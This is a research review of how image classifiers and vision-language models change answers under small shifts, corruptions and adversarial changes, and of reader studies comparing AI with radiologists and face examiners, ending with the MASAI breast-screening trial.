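A small shift can change a convolutional network's answer, even though the network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, because most networks keep only some positions at several stages, for example every second one, to save computation. Suppose a detector responds only when a dog's ear is exactly at its centre. If the ear falls on an even-numbered position, the network keeps the response. After a shift of one pixel, the ear falls on an odd-numbered position and the network discards the response. Azulay and Weiss calculate that one of the networks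 is exactly stable for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Training on randomly placed crops taught a network to ignore shifts, but only in pictures like those in the training set. Most of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. The flip rate was close to zero for test photographs that closely resembled training photographs, and close to 30% for those that resembled them least.

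Blurring the responses before discarding positions partly solved the problem, but the modified networks still changed their answers about 15% of the time on shrunken photographs. A small network that discarded no positions was perfectly stable, but this design takes too much computation for ordinary-sized pictures.

### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured average and worst-case accuracy on the same pictures. They shifted each picture by up to about 10% of its size in each direction and rotated it by up to 30 degrees. They tried 775 combinations on every picture to find the worst case.

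| Accuracy | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On the digits, the classifier was right 94% of the time after a random change, but for nearly three-quarters of the digits there was some change that made it wrong.

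The ImageNet figures also show that the classifier's errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, a classifier that was right on 63.4% of randomly changed pictures would have been right on all ten versions for only about 1% of photographs. The actual figure was 47.8%, because the errors were concentrated on certain vulnerable photographs. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the problem for this classifier. Even so, with no attacker involved, ten random tries lowered its accuracy by 28 points.

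The same change in training can also raise average accuracy more than worst-case accuracy. Training the ImageNet network on randomly shifted and rotated pictures raised its accuracy under random changes by five points and its worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, while lowering its accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten. When Engstrom and colleagues instead made ten random versions of each training picture and trained on the one on which the network did worst, worst-case accuracy rose to 52.8% with no loss of accuracy on unchanged pictures.

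A rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see, and the researchers didn't test people on the same pictures. People would probably have coped, since participants in the study of unusual poses described earlier recognised nearly all the oddly rotated objects when they had time to look. Shifts alone reduced accuracy much less, to 73.2% after a random shift and 60.4% in the worst case. Missing edges can't explain the losses, because worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%, when the researchers added a black border so that no part of the picture was cut off.

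### Fog, noise and neighbouring frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two public tests from ImageNet's validation photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. In one kind of sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

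For most of these sequences, they counted how often the answer changed from one frame to the next. As a picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18, a convolutional network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. They call this frequency the "flip probability". The "flip rate" is a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

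ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, made far fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%) and also fewer on damaged ones. But damage reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, so its better score on damaged pictures came from its higher accuracy on clean ones. It was steadier between frames, where its answer flipped at 58% of AlexNet's rate. The two kinds of stability don't always improve together. A training technique called batch normalisation made one network better at handling damaged pictures but more likely to change its answer between frames.

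Training a classifier to resist one kind of change may not protect it against another, and can even make it more vulnerable. Engstrom and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial changes to pixels. Its worst-case accuracy under simple shifts was 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. Anyone who calls a classifier "robust" therefore needs to name the changes it withstands.

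### Newer models

Some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reported significant gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P from a new training method. But *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern networks still struggled with small, realistic changes to images.

The most recent measurements are for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 changes to the pictures in two multiple-choice tests and compared nine openly available models. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, most of the mildest changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point. Severe darkening lowered it by an average of 1.6 points, and the models often lost little accuracy even under severe noise and compression. This is a clear improvement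 on 2017, when light noise halved one network's accuracy.

Changes that move or resample parts of the picture remain a problem. A mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points. The most harmful change for each model lowered its accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. Saxena and colleagues call this the "worst-case drop", but it compares average accuracy for one change at a time. Accuracy would be the same or lower if a model had to classify an image correctly under every change to get credit for it.

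Some of the 133 changes alter the correct answer. Inverting the colours lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.1 points, but it also changes the right answer to any question about an object's colour. Turning a picture upside down does the same to questions about which object is on top. Researchers have to remove such questions before they can count every changed answer as an instability.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, give a clear example of answer changes that average accuracy hides. They tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about sets of about 3,500 pictures, shifting each picture in eight ways. The model changed its answer after 6.2% of the shifts. In one set of 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell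 by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The answer changed for about 17% of the pictures under at least one of the eight shifts. If changes had been independent and equally likely for every picture, the share would have been about 40%. As with the rotated photographs, a minority of pictures accounted for most of the changes. Someone who could identify these pictures could have a person check them.

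Larger models were not steadier. The table shows the share of pictures for which at least one change of any kind altered the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Pictures with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
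| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |

These totals overstate the effect of trivial changes because they include pictures with text printed on them, such as "Answer is B". On Qwen3-VL-2B, such text changed 19.2% of answers, while random letters changed 6.4% and an empty box 4.3%. Following a printed instruction is a security problem, which is different from changing an answer after a small shift. The least accurate model in the table also has the fewest flips, another sign that a low flip rate alone doesn't make a model good.

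Wani and colleagues warn that a model's internal state can change a lot even when its answer doesn't. Their measurements support this mainly for printed text, which moved the internal state of Qwen3-VL-2B by 78% of the typical distance between two unrelated pictures on average, while small shifts moved it by only 4%. On a separate test that asked whether particular objects were present, changes to the picture made the models more inclined to answer no, which reduced false positives but increased misses. So a perturbation can change the balance between the two kinds of error as well as their number.

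*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) lists higher flip rates, from 15% to 66%, for two open models under changes such as exposure, blur and compression. These rates are hard to generalise from because they cover only the pictures used to evaluate a method for preventing flips, and those pictures may not be typical. None of the figures in the three 2026 papers cover the largest commercial models. The 6.2% flip rate can't be compared directly with the 30% for older networks, because a model choosing among a few options has fewer wrong answers to switch to than one choosing among 1,000 categories.

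### How people respond to adversarial images

Adversarial images would be stronger evidence of a difference between people and classifiers if they did not affect people. To test whether they do, some researchers have asked whether people can work out which label a classifier gave a meaningless pattern, and others have asked whether altering a photograph changes what people see in it.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) took the first approach in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, they were shown the network's label and a random alternative, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance.

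*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that the 88% is misleading about how much people and the network agreed. Someone guessing among 48 labels gets an average of one match in 48 patterns, so anyone with two or more matches counted as better than chance. The count also included half of those with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the network. The average person agreed with it on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment agreed with it on half or more of the patterns.

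Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test on ten patterns, using more plausible alternatives to the network's labels. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. They had apparently been using colour and shape to rule out implausible labels, whereas the network had over 99% confidence in one label out of 1,000.

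The new alternatives were deliberately difficult, so 28.5% isn't a typical level of agreement either. But the two papers are compatible, because people share some of the network's associations, though not nearly enough to reach its answers by themselves.

A stability test needs images with a correct answer that could stay the same, which meaningless patterns lack. Zhou and Firestone came closer with 100 handwritten digits altered to mislead a network. They asked people which digit, other than the obvious one, the network had mistaken each image for, and 89% of participants did better than chance. People could often identify the network's wrong answer, even though they would still have read the digit correctly themselves.

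Small changes to an image can alter people's answers too. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues described earlier, people who briefly saw an altered image of a cat called it a dog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that the people this method fooled were "time-limited". Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an effect on people, but an influence on perception can be much weaker than a change of answer. In their example, a network confidently relabels an elephant as a clock, while a person might dismiss the alteration as a flaw in the image.

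People are thus not immune to adversarial changes, but there is no sign that a one-pixel shift makes anybody mistake one object for another.

### What a flip implies about test accuracy

Test accuracy is evidence about how a classifier will do on new inputs, and a high flip rate may be a reason to give that evidence less weight. This bears on whether users should lose trust in a classifier after an odd error. User studies, which come later, address whether they actually do.

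When a classifier's answer changes but the object doesn't, something other than the object must have affected the answer. If the test set didn't vary that factor independently of the object, which may be the case, the classifier's score depends on a pattern in the test set that new inputs may not share.

In shortcut learning, a classifier relies on a cue that goes along with a category in its training data but doesn't define that category. Suppose a classifier recognises cows in 98% of photographs that show grass and 40% of those that don't. On a test where 95% of the photographs show grass, it scores 95%. On photographs from a farm, half of them taken in a barn with no grass in view, it scores 69%. Another classifier that recognises 95% of cows against any background scores 95% on both sets. Changing the backgrounds in the test photographs would reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

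Current tests contain shortcuts as well. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures from MMMU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, nine models still got between 20% and 27% of the questions right, compared with between 31% and 42% with the pictures. Each model could therefore get more than half of its score without the pictures.

A changed answer doesn't always indicate a shortcut. A one-pixel shift changed the networks' answers partly because they discard some positions, which is unrelated to grass or any other misleading cue. Stable answers don't rule out a shortcut either, since a small shift wouldn't affect a classifier that relied entirely on grass. A small-shift test can show that a classifier's answers are unreliable, but testing whether a shortcut is responsible requires changing the suspected cue.

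*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) goes further, inferring from adversarial examples that even classifiers with excellent test scores haven't learned "the true underlying concepts". As Firestone argues, failure under one condition doesn't prove that an ability is missing, so this conclusion is too strong. To justify giving test accuracy less weight, it is enough that the classifier's success depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

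### Rare inputs, inconsistent people and useful cues

Inputs that flip a classifier's answer may be too rare to matter, particularly for adversarial changes when nobody has a motive to attack the system. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom finds. If a test set represents the inputs a classifier will receive, the classifier's accuracy on it already reflects rare failures in proportion to how often they occur.

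The reply is much weaker for shifts, tilts and changes of size, which occur whenever a camera moves. A car's camera records the same object many times a second, so even a low flip rate can produce several labels for one object, as happened before the 2018 Uber crash described later. Repeated views can also help, because a system can combine its predictions by vote. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with their standard ImageNet network, using several random versions of each picture, worst-case accuracy rose from 31% to 40%, but accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by three percentage points.

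Flips can also be rare in the test set but common in use. Azulay and Weiss found the most flips on photographs least like the training set, and a test set from the same source contains few such photographs. A user who photographs dogs from across a field will take them all the time.

Another reply is that people are inconsistent too. They make careless mistakes, and their answers after a brief glimpse are easy to sway. A fair comparison would show the same person the same picture twice, then compare how often people and classifiers change their answers. None of the perturbation studies above did this.

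But human inconsistency would mean that human test scores deserve the same caution as a classifier's, not that the classifier's scores are better evidence. Where researchers have checked, people's scores have held up better on new images. The five trained labellers did about as well on the second set of ImageNet photographs as on the first, while the classifiers did worse.

One reply is that some fragile cues are useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a study in which networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural images. When the researchers removed fragile cues from the training pictures, networks became harder to mislead but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The cues must therefore carry information about the categories, even if people can't see it.

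People can recognize some features in adversarial perturbations. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture, which cancelled out much of the noise. For a photograph of a tree frog, the average contained visible frog-shaped features. Subtracting them from the photograph changed one network's answer from "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence to "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence, so that network had relied at least partly on the frog.

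This reply refutes the claim that an unstable classifier has learned nothing real. It also means developers may have to give up some accuracy for stability, though the network trained on the hardest of ten versions became more stable without losing accuracy. But those findings concern natural photographs much like the training data. A cue that is reliable in such photographs can fail with a different camera, and an attacker can remove it without changing the object.

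A high flip rate is little reason to doubt a classifier's accuracy on inputs like those in the test, but it is a better reason to doubt that the accuracy will hold on inputs from elsewhere. No formula converts a flip rate into how far accuracy will drop, so a developer who needs that number has to collect and label inputs from the place where the classifier will be used.

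## Studies of professionals: medical images and faces

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, volunteers or researchers. A hospital choosing between a program and its radiologists needs to know how accurately radiologists read real scans, judged against what each patient turned out to have. Medical researchers measure this with a standard experiment called a reader study, and researchers in face identification use a similar one.

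### How a reader study works

In a reader study, several clinicians and a classifier judge the same past cases, and the researchers compare each judgement with the known outcome. They usually add extra cases of disease. Screening finds only about seven cancers per 1,000 women, so a random sample of 1,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) would contain too few cancers to measure sensitivity well. Each clinician reads every case alone and either answers yes or no or rates how suspicious the case looks.

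The result should hold for other patients and for other clinicians, so the analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both. In a simple model, the average score of R readers on N cases has the variance

variance = σ_R²/R + σ_C²/N + σ_E²/(RN)

where σ_R is how much readers differ in ability, σ_C is how much cases differ in difficulty, and σ_E is whatever variation is left, such as one reader's trouble with one particular scan. Suppose readers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and a study has six readers. The first term alone gives the human average a standard error of 8/√6, or about 3.3 points, and no number of extra scans will reduce it. Such a study can measure those six radiologists precisely and still leave a lot of doubt about radiologists in general.

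Testing doctors and the classifier on the same cases removes much of the effect of case difficulty from the comparison, because a difficult set of scans lowers both scores. If the doctors' scores come from one hospital and the classifier's from another, the gap may only reflect differences between the patients.

In clinical practice, radiologists can usually look at a woman's earlier mammograms. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that these images raise specificity and leave sensitivity unchanged. Withholding them from a study therefore increases the radiologists' false alarms but does not affect a classifier that never used them.

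A confirmed outcome, such as a biopsy, avoids scoring the classifier by its agreement with other doctors.

### Few direct comparisons

By 2019 many studies of medical classifiers had been published, but very few met these conditions. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), a systematic review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 82 studies among 31,587 search results that compared classifiers with health-care professionals on medical images. Only 25 tested the classifier on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and 14 of those tested clinicians and the classifier on the same sample.

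| Pooled result of the 14 studies | Classifiers | Health-care professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

The review calls classifiers and doctors equivalent, which is somewhat stronger than the figures support. The intervals are wide enough that either could be several points ahead. The pooled figures use only the most accurate result from each study, so they may be too high for both. They also average over different diseases, so a classifier could be much better than doctors at one and much worse at another without the table showing it.

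Reviews of single diseases still have few comparisons with experts to draw on. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* could pool only three. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, which covers tears in the wall of the body's main artery, found four, involving 13 clinicians in total. The classifiers had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%, against 79% and 92% for the clinicians. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 have a tear, the classifiers would find 42 more tears than the clinicians and raise 21 more false alarms. That looks like a good trade-off for a condition that can kill within hours, but the evidence comes from only 13 clinicians.

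### Mammograms

The best-known comparison in breast screening is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), by Scott McKinney of Google Health and colleagues. It used data from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the USA, according to *AI system outperforms expert radiologists in detecting breast cancer* in Interventional News. The outcome was either a biopsy-confirmed cancer or a normal follow-up at least a year later.

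McKinney and colleagues used two human baselines. The first was the decisions that radiologists had originally made about these women. Compared with those decisions, the program reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the USA and 1.2 in the UK, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points. Because both kinds of error fell, the program did better regardless of how one weighs a miss against a false alarm. But its advantage over the American decisions was roughly three to five times its advantage over the British ones, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on which radiologists the program is compared with.

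The second baseline was a reader study with six radiologists. The program did better than all six, and its AUC (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.115 above their average, but it didn't find every cancer they found. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows one cancer, a small irregular mass, that the program caught and all six readers missed, and another, a dense mass in the same part of the breast, that all six caught and the program missed.

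A Swedish comparison from the same year reports results at a single operating point. According to MDedge's *AI algorithm on par with radiologists as mammogram reader* (2020), it covered 8,805 women, 739 of whom had breast cancer. At a specificity of 96.6%, the sensitivities were:

- 81.9% for the algorithm, or about 605 of the 739 cancers
- 77.4% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, or about 572
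- 80.1% for the second, or about 592

The algorithm found 13 more cancers than the second reader, which could easily be chance, and 33 more than the first, which is harder to explain that way.

Using doctors' original decisions as the human score measures how they performed when treating patients, but those decisions also affect which cases are counted as cancer. When a radiologist recalls a woman, the recall leads to the tests that confirm a cancer. When the program flags a cancer that the radiologist missed, it gets credit only if the cancer is found during follow-up. Otherwise, the correct alarm is counted as a false positive. This bias works against the program, so it can't explain the program's lead in the 2020 results.

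McKinney and colleagues also simulated the British system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. When the program took part, accuracy was no worse and the second reader's workload fell by 88%. Screening trials are needed to test how radiologists would behave when using such a program, because a simulation on old cases can't show this.

### General-purpose models on difficult scans

These mammography programs do one job. People now also send scans to general-purpose chatbots, and the results there have changed quickly.

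Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult cases, each an X-ray, CT or MRI image, to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models. Participants had to name the single most specific diagnosis without a list of options, and got half a point for a partly correct answer. Each model's score is the average of three runs. In November 2025 the same laboratory tested a newer model on the same cases, which it had kept private, and published the scores in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

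| | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, high-effort setting (November 2025) | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version (November 2025) | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The best model score nearly doubled in about three months. It is less certain that Gemini 3.0 Pro outperformed the trainees, because the web version led them by three points out of 50 and the model's three high-effort runs ranged from 26 to 30.

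The radiologists' lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the study's design contributed to it. Two radiologists picked the cases and kept only those with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, which excluded scans that baffle radiologists. The analysis also averaged the four radiologists' scores before testing for differences, so the statistics account for variation among cases but not among radiologists. On the other hand, the radiologists had only a single image for each case, whereas at work they also have the patient's history and usually more images.

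A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, appeared in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new scoring, which takes into account how confident readers say they are. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and came close to the radiologists.

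So most of the remaining gap comes from the models' confident wrong answers. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better by declining more cases. But even this scoring is lenient by clinical standards. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong, while few doctors would want to start treatment on a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right.

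Some new tests have no human score to compare with the models'. In *ClinEdge* (2026), published in October, seven current systems each tried 32 hard cases from real patients. Together they passed 47 of the 224 evaluations, or 21%. The paper describes the material as something a surgical trainee is expected to handle, but that is weaker evidence than trainees' scores on the same cases would be. The radiology trainees above scored only 45% on their own set of cases.

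### The same readers in the clinic and in a test

Doctors may read a scan differently when a patient is waiting for the result, whereas a classifier gives the same output either way. If doctors do, a reader study, where no patient is waiting, doesn't accurately measure how they perform at work.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions in a laboratory with their original decisions in the clinic. In the laboratory, they reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. They did significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). The abstract doesn't give the size of either effect, but a classifier that narrowly beats radiologists in a laboratory may have beaten them when they were performing somewhat worse than they do in the clinic.

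Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got a different result. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work, some in their usual clinic and some in a laboratory set up to resemble it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between their old and new decisions was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. It fell to 0.69 when readers in the laboratory had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77. The test conditions therefore reduced agreement only slightly, and overall accuracy was, if anything, higher in the test than in practice. Soh and colleagues suggest that test conditions may inflate sensitivity.

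At least part of that rise has a simpler explanation in how the cases were selected. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the original sensitivity at about 50%, far below what these readers would normally achieve. A reader who missed a cancer through a moment's inattention has a good chance of catching it the second time, so sensitivity would have risen on rereading even if the laboratory and clinic were identical.

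Soh and colleagues also offer a reason for the conflict with earlier work. In two previous studies, readers found more cancers in the clinic than in the test, but in the clinic they had computer aids or additional images that the test left out. This extra information may partly explain a difference that seemed to come from reading for a real patient.

Surroundings can affect accuracy even when neither setting involves patients. *Radiologist Self-training* compares radiologists who took practice tests at their own clinics with others who took them at workshops. In one group, specificity was 79.3% at clinics and 73.3% at workshops (P = 0.007), while sensitivity was nearly the same. Those at workshops therefore raised six more false alarms per 100 healthy cases, a bigger difference than many studies report between doctors and classifiers. But the radiologists weren't assigned to a setting at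 random, so those who went to workshops may have been less practised.

The second distortion comes from how rare the disease is. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things rarely appear. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram is nine times as common in women with cancer as in women without. In a test set where 10% of cases are cancers, the shadow means a 50% chance of cancer. In a screening clinic, where the rate is 0.7%, it means about 6%. A reader who recalls every woman with a chance above 10% would recall a woman with this shadow in the test but clear her in the clinic, despite seeing the shadow equally well in both. Readers may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

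A reader study with many added cancers should therefore make doctors look more sensitive, and less specific, than they are at work. The rereading experiments can't measure the size of this effect, because the clinic and the test differed in other ways besides how rare cancer was. If rarity had been the main influence in the 2008 study, the nine radiologists should have missed more cancers in the clinic, but they did better there overall. To isolate the effect, the same readers would have to read the same mammograms twice, once among many cancers and once among very few.

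### Examiners, students and algorithms on the same faces

Forensic facial examiners compare photographs for the police and the courts. In an earlier experiment they had at most 30 seconds per pair of faces, but casework takes days or weeks. O'Toole (2020), in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, explains that the next study was designed to let laboratories do the test on their own premises, using their usual procedures and tools such as magnification.

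*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people and algorithms on 20 pairs of photographs. The 184 participants rated each pair from +3 (strong support that it is the same person) to −3 (strong support that it isn't), and the algorithms gave each pair a similarity score. None of the algorithms had been trained on images from the collection used in the test.

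| | Number tested | Time allowed | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 3 months | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster and less formal comparisons | 30 | 3 months | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, selected for exceptional ability | 13 | 3 months | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 3 months | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | one session | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | – | 0.68 |
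| Algorithm from 2016 | – | – | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | – | – | 0.96 |

In two years, the algorithms' accuracy rose from the level of a student to slightly above that of the median examiner. These algorithms are now about nine years old, so the table shows how fast they caught up but is a poor guide to current ones.

Comparing facial examiners with students is a poor way to measure the value of the examiners' training, because the students had one session to complete the test and the examiners had three months. Fingerprint examiners also had three months, and they had a forensic background but no training in faces. Their median was 0.17 below that of the facial examiners, while the students' median was 0.25 below.

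Scores also overlapped a great deal between groups, which the medians don't show. Every specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member who made no errors. The best algorithm scored 0.96 and the median examiner 0.93, but 35% of examiners scored higher than the algorithm. With only 20 pairs, the gap between the algorithm and the median examiner is too small to rank the algorithm above examiners as a profession.

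The order of the specialist groups is just as unsettled, because the differences between them weren't statistically significant. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult test of this type and examiners scored 90%. This reverses the order in the table, but that difference wasn't significant either.

Two people with the same AUC can also differ in how often they say "strong support" and are wrong, which matters in court but which the AUC doesn't measure. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends.

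### The gain from averaging

Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen people from the same group. Two super-recognisers together had a median AUC of 0.98, and three reached 1.0, meaning every same-person pair ranked above every different-person pair. It took four examiners to reach 1.0. Ten students together reached only 0.88, below a single typical examiner.

One examiner averaged with the best algorithm also reached a median of 1.0, which was better than two examiners. One examiner averaged with the 2016 algorithm did about as well as two examiners, even though that algorithm alone was no better than a fingerprint examiner. A much weaker partner can help as much as a second expert if it errs on different pairs. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues paired online workers with an image classifier, the workers were less accurate but made different errors. The 2015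 face algorithm, however, added nothing to an examiner's judgments.

O'Toole describes a related experiment in which two people who discussed each pair of faces did no better than two people whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. Those who discussed the faces mostly settled on the more accurate partner's answer.

A median of 1.0 on 20 pairs means that the test had no pairs difficult enough for such a team to get wrong, so the team could still make mistakes in casework.

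### What the choice of difficult pairs does

Phillips and colleagues used earlier results from both people and algorithms to select highly challenging pairs. On easy pairs, nearly everyone would have scored close to 1.0, and the test couldn't have separated examiners from students. But the scores measure performance on hard pairs only, so the students' 0.68 and the 2015 algorithm's score don't show how well either matches faces in general.

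The choice of faces can also favour one side, depending on whose failures the researchers used to make it. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Phillips works, researchers chose faces that were very difficult for algorithms for an earlier test of examiners. Algorithms similar to those used for the selection will do badly on such pairs, and people will look better by comparison. Screening pairs for difficulty with both people and algorithms, as in 2018, lowers both scores, but nobody knows whether it lowers them equally.

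Police often use software to select candidate faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that imitate this by using facial recognition technology to find different people who look like the target. Picking the right face from a list of candidates is much harder than judging one pair. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers' accuracy fell from 97% when judging pairs to 76% when choosing from a list, examiners' from 90% to 69%, and students' from 82% to 46%.

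This setting also weakens the case for averaging. In the 2018 experiment, an algorithm's score added new information about a pair of faces that someone else had chosen. When the police search a database, the examiner sees only faces that the algorithm has already scored highly. If the person the police want isn't in the database, the top candidate is the wrong person, and averaging the same high score with the examiner's rating pulls the result towards a false match.

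## Trials and incidents in deployed systems

People act on the output of a deployed classifier, whereas the answers in a reader study don't affect any patient's treatment. The harm from an error in deployment therefore also depends on how staff respond and how the rest of the system handles a wrong answer. A randomised trial can measure these effects by using the classifier for one group of people and the usual procedure for another. Where nobody has run a trial, most of the public evidence comes from outside testers and accident investigations.

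### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in the share of women who have cancer.

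In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and, on mammograms scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the screening found. A later paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), covers interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

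| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers and recalled 83 more women, so only seven more women had a false alarm. The detection rate was 29% higher, with a 95% interval of 9% to 51%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a rise of about 20% that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Screening finds so few cancers that a sample of 80,000 women was slightly too small to establish a difference of that size.

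The number of readings fell by 44%. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so nearly all of the reduction was in second readings. Readings beyond one per woman fell by 86%, from about 56,800 to 8,200. McKinney and colleagues had simulated a similar fall of 88% in the second reader's workload for Britain, though with a different program used in a different way.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The AI group had 12% fewer per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that AI support is unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers much, but not that it lowers the rate.

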